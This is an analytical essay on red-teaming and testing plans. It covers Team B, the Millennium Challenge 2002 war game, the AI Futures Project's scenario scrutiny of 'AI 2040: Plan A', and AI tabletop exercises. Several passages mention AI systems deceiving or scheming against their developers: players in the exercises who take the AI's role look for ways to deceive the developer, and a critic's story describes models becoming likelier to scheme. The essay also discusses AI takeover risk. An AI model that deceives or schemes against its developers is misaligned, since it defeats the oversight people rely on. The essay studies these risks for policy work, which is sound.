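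Moynihan also observed that within about a year Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. That is evidence of the team's influence, but not of its accuracy. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, whom *Team B* quotes, wrote after most of the records became public that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. The team had described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and predicted that the Soviet military would grow and modernise at an awesome pace.

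Wallop and Garthoff could both be right. The agencies may have understated the Soviet threat for ten years, and Team B may then have overstated it in its forecast for the next ten. Because Pipes's team included only one kind of critic, it was likely to look for places where the agencies had understated the threat, not where they had exaggerated it. Replacing the agencies' analysts with such a team would have introduced the opposite bias.

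The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted outside critiques to continue, but from broadly representative groups and under closer monitoring. Wallop feared that this would produce more of the bland consensus that had caused the trouble, and preferred separate teams that each made the best possible case. A sponsor could satisfy both by appointing teams with opposite leanings and giving them the same evidence and the same question. For the plan to license large training runs, it might appoint one team that thinks licences are too weak and another that thinks they cost too much. If it appointed only the first, it might receive a long and accurate list of loopholes but never learn that the law would drive small developers out of business.

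### Millennium Challenge 2002

Team B's sponsors influenced the result mainly by choosing its members. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 chose a red-team leader they knew would be difficult, and intervened after he won.

Congress had ordered the exercise to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with the army, navy, air force and marines taking part together. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information. One supporting idea was operational net assessment, in which staff study an enemy's politics, economy and society as well as its forces to predict how it will react. Another was effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomatic,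 economic and other pressure.

According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the exercise took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and involved 13,500 service members at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. In a scenario set in 2007, a "Blue" team of 350, playing the American force, faced a "Red" opposing force of 90, which most people took to represent Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, picked him partly because he was a "devious sort of guy", and announced beforehand that Red would have free play and could win.

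Van Riper had reasons for distrust. In an exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts.

In 2002 Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says he decided to strike first because the United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, and Blue had twice ignored his offers to talk. He rehearsed the attack with about two thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react. Red avoided radio where it could, using couriers for sensitive orders and flashing lights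 to launch aircraft.

Red then fired missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's fleet. Zenko reports that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. The controllers later recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

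Kernan had the virtual fleet refloated because real troops were waiting to practise a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Restarting was defensible, since a war game that stops after ten minutes can't test anything else. The controllers also restricted what Red could do, both before the attack and after it. Van Riper recorded each restriction and rated its effect on the assessment of the concepts:

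| Restriction on Red | Reason the organisers gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red could not attack Blue's forces as they deployed, before the exercise began | Blue could not adjust its orders during that period | Moderate |
| Red could not start major attacks at night | Blue had too few staff to play around the clock | Significant |
| From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Blue had not created the conditions for the landing | Very significant |
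| Red could not use chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the Red commander's character | Significant |
| Red had to surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the forces to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

On 29 July the controllers ordered Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. They also forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue's special forces killed him on schedule. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

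His ratings are more persuasive because he did not treat every restriction as fatal. He considered the lack of independent reporters in the simulated media a minor problem, for instance, and he acknowledged that his team couldn't observe some of what the exercise was testing. But he concluded that the organisers had scripted a Blue victory and could credibly present the event only as a training exercise.

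### The organisers' reply

Kernan answered in September, in a briefing the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He denied that the outcome had been decided in advance and said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. An experiment, he said, had to produce data on particular concepts within a fixed time. If Red had used chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited for them to disperse or landed elsewhere, but Kernan said he had neither the time nor another training area. He regretted using the term "free play".

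He also doubted that the sinking was realistic. Blue's real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet was much closer to Red than the navy would have chosen. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because the software kept attacking civilian traffic. These are good reasons not to conclude that speedboats and missiles would have sunk a real carrier group in ten minutes.

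But the attack also exposed a weakness that did not depend on the number of ships. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, told reporters that operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue's staff "see all, know all", and that it had obviously failed. He had watched Red prepare its strike and wondered why the staff did not notice. Blue's commander had sensed the danger from conversations with other officers, but his staff had no idea. Kernan held back operational net assessment and effects-based operations for more work, and sent forward only two of the four main concepts. The organisers therefore learned more from Red than the scripted ending suggests.

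Cash distinguished a red team from an opposing force, much as the British distinguish a red team from a red cell. In his view, a red team attacks a concept from the day someone starts writing it, while an opposing force gives the other side an enemy to fight, and its commander has to accept limits. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens any claim that Blue's later success supported the concepts, because Red's defeat is not evidence for them if the controllers told Red to lose.

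Other officials made stronger claims than Kernan did. According to Zenko, they said at press conferences that the exercise had validated every major concept. Joint Forces Command conceded in its 752-page final report, which the public did not see for years, that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". Van Riper's report stayed secret even longer. Nate Jones, who requested it in 2013 while at the National Security Archive, wrote in The Spokesman-Review that the government took 11 years to release it and that it contradicts parts of the official account.

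According to Zenko, Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and set out to win in order to expose their flaws, so he was not a neutral judge of them. Zenko also thinks the exercise did some good. General B. B. Bell, Blue's commander, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and became a leading advocate of red teams. Bell estimates that he later had at least 20 set up.

### Protecting a finding from its sponsor

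A sponsor who controls the rules can change the game so that a finding no longer affects the result, without hiding or disputing the finding. Organisers sometimes have to intervene, because software produces errors and time runs out. Yanoschik, writing in 2011 for a US Army experimentation branch, argued that they should never override a simulation on the spur of the moment. Participants lose confidence in the model unless there are established procedures that everyone has been told about in advance.

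The officers who wanted to complete the landing also decided what Red could do, so procedures alone would not have protected Van Riper's result. A person outside the sponsor's chain of command could approve rule changes and log the reason for each. The red team could also publish its own account alongside the official one.

Organisers can also treat everything after a restart as a separate test. Suppose that in an exercise on the licensing plan, the person playing a large developer moves its training runs abroad on the first morning. The organisers may still want to bring the developer back to see how the licensing office handles an application. They should then report the relocation as the result of the first test, and state that the second test assumed the developer had stayed.

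## AI 2040: Plan A, a strategy tested by writing out its scenario

Team B and Paul Van Riper attacked plans that other people had written. Planners can also test their own draft by writing a story in which it succeeds. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit research group, calls this method scenario scrutiny and used it to test AI 2040: Plan A, a strategy it published in July 2026. In the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. After publication, readers attacked the plan in public, one of them by writing a rival story.

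### Writing the story of a plan's success

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explained the method in October 2025. The writer adds the proposed policy to a plausible future and keeps asking what happens next. The writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company or country in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story. One reader objected that real governments often act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs. The method allows for such behavior if the writer states the reason for it.

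The project treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement. It compares the story to the blueprint and structural calculations that a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but the client can safely reject a builder who has none.

Some proposals fail because they have almost no content. The project's example is a call for "democratic, multinational" development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Writing the scene where the multinational body first meets requires deciding who votes and who owns the chips. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy, such as retraining workers because governments did so after earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI can do all office work and is learning to run robots, the retrained workers soon lose their new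 jobs too.

A plan may also leave out what to do after reaching its goal. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the winner would do next. China might have its own AGI a year later. In the meantime, the United States could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a licence or enjoy the economic growth. A strategy that doesn't choose among these explains little about why winning matters.

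Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice, especially the assumption that people will ignore their own incentives. The drafters of a treaty on AI safety might forget that the countries signing it would otherwise be racing each other and will probably look for ways out of it. A reviewer can look for such assumptions by interrupting the story with "what if?" questions. What if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if the treaty lasts long enough for China to build its own supply of advanced chips?

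The project's most contentious example is about legal liability for the harm that AI causes. In its story, an American company has an AI that makes its research 50 times faster, but the company can't tell whether the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company has to choose between risking loss of control and losing its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects the decision. AI 2040: Plan A accepts that supporters of liability may be worried about other problems, such as criminals misusing AI, or may want only a modest improvement. It asks them how much they would have to change the most likely story for liability to make a difference.

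The same questions reveal a gap in the plan to license large training runs. Suppose the office refuses a licence to a large developer. The developer still has a loan to repay and a data centre full of idle chips, which it might use to improve a model it already owns, in several runs that each fall below the threshold. The drafters would then have to decide whether further training of an old model counts as a new run. They could easily have missed this question if they had ended a vague draft at the refusal and assumed that it prevented a dangerous model.

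### The missing verification technology

The team found a flaw in its own plan by writing out the scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either country had an AI that could write software better than the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that each side was complying, and that much of this technology did not exist yet. The team therefore added, earlier in the story, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

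A list of recommendations could have included both a pause and research on verification without anyone noticing the problem, because the two conflict only once someone gives them dates. The Georgetown researchers' questions about AI proposals might have revealed that the verification technology was missing, but not how early work on it had to begin.

The discovery also affected the project's current recommendations. The project now keeps a public page that tracks the state of verification technology and lists the work engineers still need to do. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the necessary equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

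This is the best evidence for scenario scrutiny so far, but it is a single example that the method's inventors chose. Nobody has compared the flaws writers find this way with those a premortem or an outside reviewer would find in the same plan.

### What a scenario can hide

The AI Futures Project admits that the method has drawbacks. A scenario takes much longer to read than the list of main points that busy officials need. It has to follow one path, so the writer can't easily include an event with a 38% chance of happening, and readers may argue about details that don't matter to the plan. Being concrete may make writers more confident even though they are still confused about parts they glossed over. They may also become too attached to one future. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, as writers can after spending months on a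 scenario.

This last danger is more worrying because scenario scrutiny involves imagining success, which left participants in Gandhi's study more overconfident than a premortem did. The project's remedies are to write several scenarios with different starting conditions and to ask outsiders to look for remaining confusions. Drafters could also write the story of the plan's failure as carefully as the story of its success.

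AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario, shows how a story can conceal its authors' uncertainty. Published in April 2025, it forecast that AI companies would automate their own research in 2027. *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives (Hamamoto, 2026), reports that when the team started writing, project director Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance of events moving that fast. By the time they finished, his median date for AGI was 2028, and the other authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. A reader who remembered only the title would have had an earlier date in mind than any of these medians.

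### What Plan A proposes

The project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". It starts from a world in which superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if governments did nothing. In the story, the United States proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies can keep running their existing models.

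Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Developers slow down whenever safety requires it. They publish almost all their research. Many companies and countries can catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly. The two governments keep progress reversible, so if the deal collapses, neither side is left with a huge stock of new chips.

To achieve the last of these, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize or destroy the other's newest computers without attacking its homeland. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

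In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers pause again. They spend the next few years using these AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. From 2040, they move carefully towards superintelligence.

### Who saw the drafts

The AI Futures Project listed wargames and expert feedback among the sources of AI 2027, along with trend extrapolation and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. It also values its tabletop exercises, in which participants play the main actors, because each player pursues the interests of their own role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium.

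Thomas Larsen led Plan A's six authors, and several outsiders helped. Alexander rewrote some sections. Staff at Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, worked on the plan for many months, according to a comment one of them left under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

The team overlooked at least one piece of advice. A co-author of a 2025 deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction complained in the same discussion that Plan A used a very similar idea without citing it, even though he had told the team so before publication. The team apologised for the oversight and promised a footnote. The mistake was minor, but it illustrates the value of requiring teams to respond to reviewers. A simple log of comments and responses would probably have caught it.

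All of these helpers already took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, so they were good at improving the plan's details but less likely to question its premises, such as explosive economic growth. Team B had a similar limitation, although its sponsors chose one-sided critics, while this project's helpers were mostly sympathetic.

### The authors' estimates

Eli Lifland, one of the project's authors, wrote its comparison of Plan A with several rivals. The table gives the estimates that Hamamoto found on the project's website on 4 October 2026. They may have changed since, because the project keeps revising the site. An "automated coder" is an AI that can do an AI company's programming.

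| Plan | Time from automated coder to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead on safety | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical force | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
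| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors. The other estimates are Lifland's, and they assume the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Since his estimates assume only an attempt, they presumably include futures in which the deal with China collapses.

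Other statements by the authors give different numbers. An 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" is adopted, and in it Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. The authors' individual estimates on the website imply a 19–30% risk of takeover under Plan A. Greenblatt (2025), by another of the authors, put the risk at only 7% for an earlier "Plan A" with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. These numbers don't necessarily contradict one another, because the plans and outcomes were defined differently each time, but a reader who takes one from a news story could easily compare it with a number that measures something else.

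The estimates are useful mainly for deciding what to campaign for. On Lifland's numbers, a campaign that moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk of takeover by 0.47 points, because Plan A is 47 points better at avoiding it. Moving one point from Plan D to domestic regulation lowers the risk by 0.20 points. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do more good if it could move more than 2.35 times as much probability as a campaign for Plan A. That may well be possible, since most governments find it easier to pass a law than to reach a deal with a rival. AI 2040 also gives a higher range for domestic regulation, 8–25%, than for Plan A.

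### Political will in Washington and Beijing

Alexander acknowledges that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have a reason to. This is defensible, because the project is meant to show American officials where good decisions could lead. But it means the equilibrium test doesn't fully apply to the country on which the whole plan depends. If it did, the writers would have to explain why AI companies fail to block the deal, and why a president accepts the stock market crash that would probably follow.

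A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement similarly objected that no government takes over the AI companies in the scenario, even though presidential candidates compete to offer dramatic ideas about AI. The reader thought that a takeover would be popular, that American law already provided a basis for it, and that no government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A takeover could change Plan A considerably, because the government that signed the deal would also own the laboratories bound by it.

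The project's team mostly concedes the point about political will. *Additional research for Plan A*, published the day after the plan, includes the reply that it "probably won't happen". The team still wants to pitch the plan to the present administration and to later ones, because AI's growing effects may make large and unprecedented actions more acceptable. Alexander makes the same case using the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. This is a good reason to write Plan A, but it doesn't make the president in the story more believable.

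Another reader pointed out that the scenario separates the president, Congress and the heads of AI companies, but treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could still weaken the leaders who had to sign it. Someone replied that without a deal those leaders would lose the race to the United States and might lose power or even their lives. This person added that the leaders currently see AI as merely an important economic and military technology. If so, they don't yet feel the danger that is supposed to make them sign, and Plan A depends on them changing their minds by 2029.

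### Publishing the algorithms

The project wants companies to publish their research so that outsiders can spot unsafe methods and nobody can secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomed the proposal because people could learn which things are frightening and stop doing them.

One critic feared researchers would discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Under Plan A they would publish it, and controls on large data centres would no longer help. He wanted security clearances, and criminal penalties for sharing advanced research. The project answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and would have the usual drawbacks of restricting speech. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew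 the algorithm, since either could run it in secret. The critic admitted this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

The plan depends on the most capable AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and the two sides disagree about whether it will. One defender of the plan estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware unlikely. A reader sensibly proposed tracking how quickly ordinary hardware becomes able to run what only the leading laboratories could run a year earlier. If ordinary hardware caught up quickly, the governments would know that their main method of control was weakening.

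The project also expects publication to slow research down, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors can copy. Nevin Freeman, who hosts the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, suggested to Romeo Dean, a co-author, that publication could instead attract more talent to the field, because many researchers want to publish. According to a participant in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean found this compelling and said that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown had to come from regulation instead. The concession is important because regulators then have to recognise dangerous research and stop it in time.

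The critic who wrote a rival story doubted that they could. In his version, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect the AI has also become smarter and write to the American safety institute. The institute has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. It is also handling complaints about a biased European model and an overly persuasive Brazilian one. By the time it has talked to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest the new models are more likely to scheme against their developers. After another month, the institute reaches the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East.

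The critic concluded that governments could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way. The number is a guess, but the story is a fair use of the project's method because it describes what an overworked agency would do next. To answer the story, Plan A would need a scenario covering the same months with a better institute, including an explanation of how the institute got its staff and authority.

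Publishing algorithms also fits badly with the principle of reversibility, because governments can't withdraw a published algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. AI 2040 acknowledges this and aims for most progress to come from larger training runs. Some algorithmic progress would still happen, and according to AI 2040, alignment research could hardly avoid producing it.

### Hidden chips and a broken deal

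Plan A doesn't require either country to trust the other, so the plan depends heavily on how many chips a cheating country could hide. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the project sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Alexander says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

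The scenario includes a branch in which China runs such a covert project. One reader was baffled that the project would need more than ten years to finish when the world had stopped only about a year short of superintelligence. An author replied that progress depends heavily on compute. The covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The secret project would therefore have about one two-hundredth of that research compute. But it could also read everyone else's published algorithms, and the author acknowledged that a lot depends on how much this helps.

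Another reader thought the plan focused too much on open betrayal, such as leaving the treaty, when quiet and deniable cheating was more likely. He noted that the plan sets precise targets for counting chips but none for detecting forbidden research hidden inside permitted work. Without such a target, negotiators could keep making the chip count more precise without knowing how much forbidden research was going on.

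The deal could also leave the world worse off if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the world keeps building chips while the deal lasts, so if it breaks down, the race to superintelligence will be much faster than it would have been without Plan A. Kokotajlo agrees that compute could by then have increased by a factor of ten or even a hundred. How much this matters depends on the risk without the plan. Someone who thinks racing is 99% likely to end in extinction has little reason to worry about a faster race. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, has more reason to worry, because Plan A could cause the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent.

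The project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which also has practical difficulties. A reader calculated that Mongolia's grid supplies about two gigawatts, while training a single recent model took about one. The project replied that the data centres would need new power stations wherever they were built, so the companies might as well build them in Mongolia. This solves the engineering problem if there is enough time. It would be harder to ensure that each government believes, during a crisis, that the other would destroy computers worth a large part of its economy.

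### The growth figures

In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with a usual American rate of about 3% a year. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative policy research group, seriously doubted that any realistic scenario could include such a year. Pethokoukis wrote that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich economy. That would be about 8.4% a year. He also asked whether people would accept a fall in the employment rate to around 12%.

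The authors are uncertain about the exact numbers and have changed some of them. At publication, Alexander described an annual payment to citizens that started at $25,000 in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035. By October, the website listed $45,000 for 2032 and about $1 million for 2035. The authors confidently defend the general claim that AI will transform the economy and give governments a lot of money to distribute. *Additional research for Plan A* notes that most economists expect growth to stay near 3%, and calls for more economic work that takes AGI seriously.

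A reader with experience of industrial sites objected that researchers underestimate physical work. Folding sheet metal, for instance, is very hard to automate, and a new factory needs permits and raw materials however capable its robots are. The project answered a similar objection by saying that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having robots that can build factories. But the first doesn't imply the second, because software can improve in days, while a mine or a power station takes years to build.

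Much of Plan A could still work if growth were slower. Inspectors can count chips whether the economy grows by 5% or 50%, and slower growth would give regulators more time. But the political case for the plan would be weaker. Alexander argues that AI will produce a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who want rapid growth. If the surplus were small, governments would find it harder to compensate people who had lost their jobs or to persuade investors to accept the slowdown. The plan's assumption about political will, already its weakest, therefore depends on the growth figures.

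### Shutting down instead

In Plan S, governments stop work on more capable AI indefinitely. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might even be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to fail eventually, plausibly within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have had only weaker AIs to study until then, so the race would restart with less progress on safety.

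Alexander supports this with the history of arms control. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These precedents are also a problem for Plan A, which needs a deal between rivals to hold from 2029 to 2040.

One critic proposed destroying the supply chain for advanced chips so that a breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous. Governments would dismantle the chip factories, the machines that print the chips and the equipment for making those machines. He thought that if the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild everything and train advanced AI again, which would give them time to negotiate. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful if nobody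 else had many. The critic answered that chips tend to break after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that an AI without robots or factories to control would have trouble conquering anyone.

The exchange ended without a clear winner, partly because the project had not written the two scenarios in equal detail. An author explained that he had given Plan S and the other alternatives less detail and no definite ending. A reader noticed that the Plan S story appeared to let chip production and research continue, which would make the eventual race faster. Supporters of a shutdown would be unlikely to include that. The comparison would be fairer if people who preferred a shutdown had written the Plan S scenario, as in dialectical inquiry. *Additional research for Plan A* puts such competing scenarios at the top of its list of further work and mentions that the project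 may offer prizes for useful research.

### What changed after publication

The project corrected small errors quickly. When one reader mistook the website's "employment rate" for the opposite of the unemployment rate, the project added an explanatory note. It kept updating its list of changes until at least 23 September.

The most important revision concerned the order of the steps. In Plan A, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. By the end of July Kokotajlo was telling 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. On 5 August the project published four tentative options for domestic regulation:

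- a temporary pause in making the most capable models better, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of a company's compute for serving customers, perhaps 70%, and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, perhaps 25%
- a limit on which models a company may use to automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

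Together, the two suggested minimums would leave only 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including research to make its models more capable. By comparison, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the leading laboratories spend about half their compute on AI research, and suggested reducing this to roughly 10%.

Critics may not have caused the revision, since the original comparison already included a version of Plan A that started with domestic regulation. But the new order of steps lets the plan begin before China agrees. It also weakens one of the original arguments for the deal, that American companies can't slow down without letting China overtake them.

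The project's forecasts changed as well. Its model of AI progress depends partly on how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI must complete reliably before it counts as an automated coder. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of this length from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, that change alone would bring the forecast forward by about six months. An outside reviewer should therefore examine this estimate at least as closely as the data.

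On 16 August the project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and estimated that events were unfolding 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, before the deal in Plan A begins. The team has said that starting the deal that late would make covert projects much more dangerous. If his median is right and the verification equipment takes two years to prepare, the crash programme that the team moved forward in its story would have to start almost immediately.

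## Tabletop exercises: Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After series

When planners write a scenario, the same few people decide what every actor does, including the actors who want the plan to fail. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the actors and make decisions in turns. Someone playing an AI company that is trying to win a race may think of a move the planners missed.

### How an exercise runs

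Suppose the drafters of the plan to license large training runs want to try it out. They could invite a dozen people for an afternoon and proceed like this:

1. Each person or small team takes a role, such as the licensing office, a large developer, a minister or a foreign government, and receives goals and resources to match.
2. Everyone hears the opening situation, and some players also get private information. Only the developer's team might know, for instance, that it has rented a second data centre abroad.
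3. In each turn, which may stand for a day or for several years, the teams negotiate and then commit to their actions, some of them in secret.
4. A facilitator decides what happens as a result, sometimes with the help of dice or written rules, and describes the new situation.
5. After the last turn comes the debrief, in which the players step out of their roles and discuss what surprised them and what they would do differently.

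The facilitator has a lot of influence. If the developer hides a training run in its foreign data centre, the facilitator decides whether the office notices, and the whole plan depends on that decision. Some organisers therefore appoint separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, to give players less reason to suspect the facilitator of bias.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation, and their answers usually have no consequences. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan, as Millennium Challenge 2002 did.

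### Exploring the future and testing a plan

Organisers can use an exercise to explore what might happen, by describing a situation and letting the players respond freely, or to test a specific plan. To test a plan, they have to give the players its text, ask some of them to get around it, and check whether it produces the result its drafters promised.

The best-known AI exercises are exploratory. Intelligence Rising, a game from researchers in Britain and the United States, mainly teaches players about AI risk. In RAND's Day After exercises, participants consider what officials would want to have ready in a crisis. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the research institute CIGI held a similar full-day exercise in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

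The AI Futures Project also uses its exercise to explore, and drew on about 25 sessions when it wrote AI 2027. Players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading AI company, and someone plays the AI systems. This last role is useful because a player who pursues an AI's own goals will look for ways to deceive its developer, a possibility the other players might not consider until the facilitator raised it. But no human player can think of everything that a superintelligence would, so the facilitator has to guess how well its schemes would work.

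### The rules and players of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In the later version, two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, every team chooses two policy actions in its own words, such as blockading Taiwan or giving more visas to AI researchers, and decides which AI research to pursue.

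Each team commits to its actions before learning what the others are doing. The facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Teams advance through four levels of technology by doing research. The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

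Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had eight to 12 players. The groups came from universities, think tanks, training courses, four AI companies and two insurers, among others. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance, or were training to. The researchers' breakdown has no category for government, though it lists three groups as "other".

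### What players kept doing

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 12 recurring patterns and list a relevant rule of the game beside most of them. The table covers six of these patterns and how far the rules produced each one.

| Pattern | What usually happened | How the rules may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Firms told governments that safety was important but put off their own safety work until the end | Teams had their own victory conditions |
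| The loser attacks | In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing | Cyber and military scores gave it the means |
| Agreements break down | In the few games with a deal to slow down, usually at least one team secretly broke it | The facilitator asked each party in private whether it would comply |
| Governments react late | They dealt with the problems of existing AI while companies moved on to the next level | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
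| Teams steal research | Theft of AI secrets was common and could change the result late in a game | Every team had a cyber-power score and could act in secret |
| Elections disrupt plans | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements | Dice decided an American election every two turns |

The slow governments in the games are weak evidence about real governments, because the designers built much of that slowness into the game. The broken agreements are more informative, since players could have chosen to comply, and they are a warning for Plan A's deal between the United States and China. But many of the players' treaties were hasty, and nobody played under Plan A's terms, because the games ended two years before the AI Futures Project published it. The facilitators also made cheating harder when players had put more effort into verification, as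 Plan A does.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay over safety concerns. No team did, although many of the players knew about the risks and had argued for safety while playing a company. In some games the players agreed to pause before anyone had reached that level, and these games often went better. A drafter could reasonably conclude that a plan should require that the decision to stop be made well before the end of a race. But players know that a game is nearly over and that nobody will get hurt, so they may be more willing to take the risk than a real chief executive would be.

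### What the facilitators concede

The three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories, both deliberately and without noticing. They also learned from one another's games, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

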